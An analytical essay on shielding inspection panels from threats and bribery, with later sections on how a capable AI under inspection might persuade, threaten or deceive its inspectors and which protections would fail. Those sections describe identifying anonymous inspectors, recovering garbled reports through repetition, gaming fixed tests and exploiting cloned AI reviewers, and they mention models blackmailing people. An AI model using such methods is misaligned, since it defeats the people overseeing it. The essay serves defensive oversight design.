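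Suppose three vets vote on whether a dangerous plant may stay open, and each would suffer a harm of 4, to conscience and reputation, if it did. The owner can do each of them a harm of only 1, so a vet deciding alone would defy him. But suppose they vote openly by majority, and he promises to hurt anyone who votes for closure. A vet who expects both colleagues to give in would then suffer the harm of 1 for defying him, and the plant would stay open anyway. All three may therefore obey a threat that each would have defied alone. They may also defeat it, because two vets who know that closure needs both their votes will vote for it.

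With a secret vote, each vet is again as willing to close the plant as she would be if she were deciding alone. Suppose the owner sees only the result and threatens to hurt all three vets unless the plant stays open. Whenever a vet's vote decides the result, she loses 4 if the plant stays open and 1 if it closes, so she votes for closure. Allowing any one vet to close the plant also helps, because frightened colleagues can't outvote her. If the vote is open, though, each may wait for another to take the risk. If they act independently and reason alike, each objects half the time, and there is a one-in-eight chance that nobody does.

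The safest arrangement combines secret votes with a veto for every member, so the owner has to threaten all three with harm worth more than 4. It also causes more false alarms. If each vet wrongly objects to a safe plant 5% of the time, the plant fails about 14% of its inspections.

Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, study panels of this kind and find threats harder to deter than bribes, because the inspectee spends nothing when a threat works. The panel therefore has to grow with the total amount the inspectee can spend on punishing people. In one of their examples, five members are enough to deter bribery. If the inspectee can also threaten punishments costing up to three times what approval is worth to him, their formula gives ten members.

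Keeping the members anonymous can save the principal money. In the same example, one expert chosen secretly from a pool of at least 25 resists bribery as well as five named experts do, because a briber would have to pay the whole pool. With a somewhat smaller pool, the principal does best to announce the panel's size but keep its members' identities secret. If it hid the size too, the inspectee would suspect it of cutting the panel to save money.

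Name-Correa and Yildirim also recommend making members justify an approval, since a false approval then takes more work. The justification would have to be unsigned to keep its writer's identity secret.

### Conflicts with protection against bribery

Open voting helps the public catch a member who has taken a bribe, but it also shows a violent inspectee whom to hurt. In Dal Bó's model, which covers bribes but not threats, whether open voting is worthwhile depends on how much members lose from a bad project and from dismissal. Suppose each member of a three-person committee loses 4 if a bad project passes and 1 if the public throws her out of office. Bribing the committee costs about 3 if it votes openly and 10 if it votes secretly, so secrecy is better. If each member instead loses 1 from the project and 4 from dismissal, bribing the committee costs 10 either way, and open voting has the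 advantage of letting the public remove corrupt members. Adding threats to the model would weaken the case for open voting even in this second example.

Job security has a similar drawback. An inspector whom nobody can dismiss doesn't have to fear losing her salary, but she is also worth more to a briber because she will stay in the job longer. Garbling and immunity from lawsuits can also protect the wrong people. Chassang and Padró i Miquel warn that protecting whistleblowers may end up "empowering scoundrels".

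The hardest conflict is over how to treat an inspector who has given in. A principal that wants frightened inspectors to come forward has to forgive them, but a bribed inspector can then claim she was frightened. This is especially hard to disprove when the money and the threat came in the same offer, as they did in Colombia. Forgiving only those who report quickly and give up the money is probably the best compromise, though it would exclude inspectors who were too frightened to come forward in time.

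### An AI inspectee that argues better than its inspectors

An AI system may eventually be better than its inspectors at searching for information, planning and arguing. There is already good evidence about arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who argued about British policy issues they had helped choose and researched in advance.

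The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them only narrowed the gap. The models could change behaviour as well as opinions. Professional fundraisers increased donations from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence, and an AI model increased them by 21.3 pence.

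The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at spotting false claims.

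Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems as possible targets. Their participants were members of the public with no evidence to check and no duty to get the answer right, so professional inspectors may well do better. But knowing more about the issue gave only modest protection. The AI's advantage was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less.

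An agency could limit the length and speed of an AI inspectee's messages and require evidence for each claim. These rules would also slow down honest explanations, and a limited AI still argues as well as a champion debater. A delay before the decision might also help. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by five to ten months after the conversations, but nobody measured it after a day or a week, which is as long as most inspections could wait.

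Persuasion makes the other defences harder to maintain, even though it isn't coercion. An AI that can't frighten an inspector might convince her manager that she is unreasonable, or convince officials to relax a fixed limit.

### Which protections would survive?

The other abilities of such an inspectee are less well tested. In the blackmail and reviewer experiments, researchers gave the models their leverage, and MJ Rathbun attacked a man whose name was public. The rest of this assessment is therefore inference from how each protection works.

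Anonymity would probably be among the first protections to fail. An AI might recognise an inspector from her writing, her working hours or the questions she asks. It might not even need to identify her, since it could easily send a threat to everyone in the pool. More people could then report the threat, but a message from a disposable account may be hard to trace.

Keeping fewer secrets would also protect an inspector less if the inspectee were a capable AI, because it could connect scattered public facts she had never thought of as secret, or invent something damaging. Keeping the AI out of her email and off her computer would still deny it a great deal of information.

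Garbling holds up better because intelligence can't recover information that an outcome doesn't contain. But patience can. In the Bangladeshi survey, a single recorded complaint of sexual harassment had about a 29% chance of being genuine. Suppose the company repeated the survey, garbled each answer afresh and let the inspectee see the records. After three complaints in a row from the same worker, the chance that she meant them would be

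0.077 ÷ (0.077 + 0.923 × 0.2³) ≈ 91%,

if workers never changed their answers. The system could prevent this by drawing the random change once for each worker and reusing it. That also makes it harder to notice when a worker's situation changes.

When consequences are fixed, the inspector doesn't have to win an argument, which is a great advantage against a better debater. However, a capable inspectee may find a way to pass the test while remaining dangerous. An owner who knows where the vet takes her samples can keep that spot clean, and an AI could do the equivalent far more cleverly. The principal would need to vary its tests and keep some secret, which restores some of the discretion that the fixed rule removed.

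Penalties deter an AI less than they deter an owner who fears prison. A model that expects to be shut down has little to lose by making a threat. The law can punish the company that runs the model, which gives the company a reason to prevent threats but may not influence the model. A credible promise to preserve retired models that haven't threatened anyone might deter a model that cares about being preserved.

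A commitment not to yield looks like the most durable protection on the list, because it doesn't depend on the inspector outwitting anyone. It has to bind the principal too, or the inspectee will threaten the principal instead. It doesn't protect against deception, which worked better than threats on AI reviewers.

### AI inspectors and the people who run them

The AI reviewers' resistance to threats suggests that using an AI model as the inspector would remove much of the inspectee's leverage. But the model's operator owns its computers, writes its instructions and can replace it overnight, so an inspectee with leverage over the operator could still influence the inspection. When a developer uses its own models to check its other models, the developer is both the operator and the inspectee. It could make the AI inspector more lenient by changing a few lines of its instructions, whereas Enron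 needed its auditor's cooperation to get rid of Carl Bass.

The principal could run the inspector itself, or at least control its instructions and keep its records. AI developers would then have to let an outsider's system examine confidential models, which they may resist for legitimate commercial reasons. The principal would also need enough expertise to notice if the inspector stopped working properly.

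AI inspectors on a panel may be less independent of one another than they appear. Suppose a threat or a false argument has a 20% chance of working on each inspector, and approval needs the votes of all three. The chance of a false approval is 0.2³, or 0.8%, if the inspectors are independent, but still 20% if they are copies of one model that respond identically. An inspectee that obtained a copy of the model could also test messages on it in private until one worked.

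Combining models from different developers with human inspectors would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. It would also give the inspectee more operators to pressure. That matters less if every member can block approval, because the inspectee then has to sway all of them.
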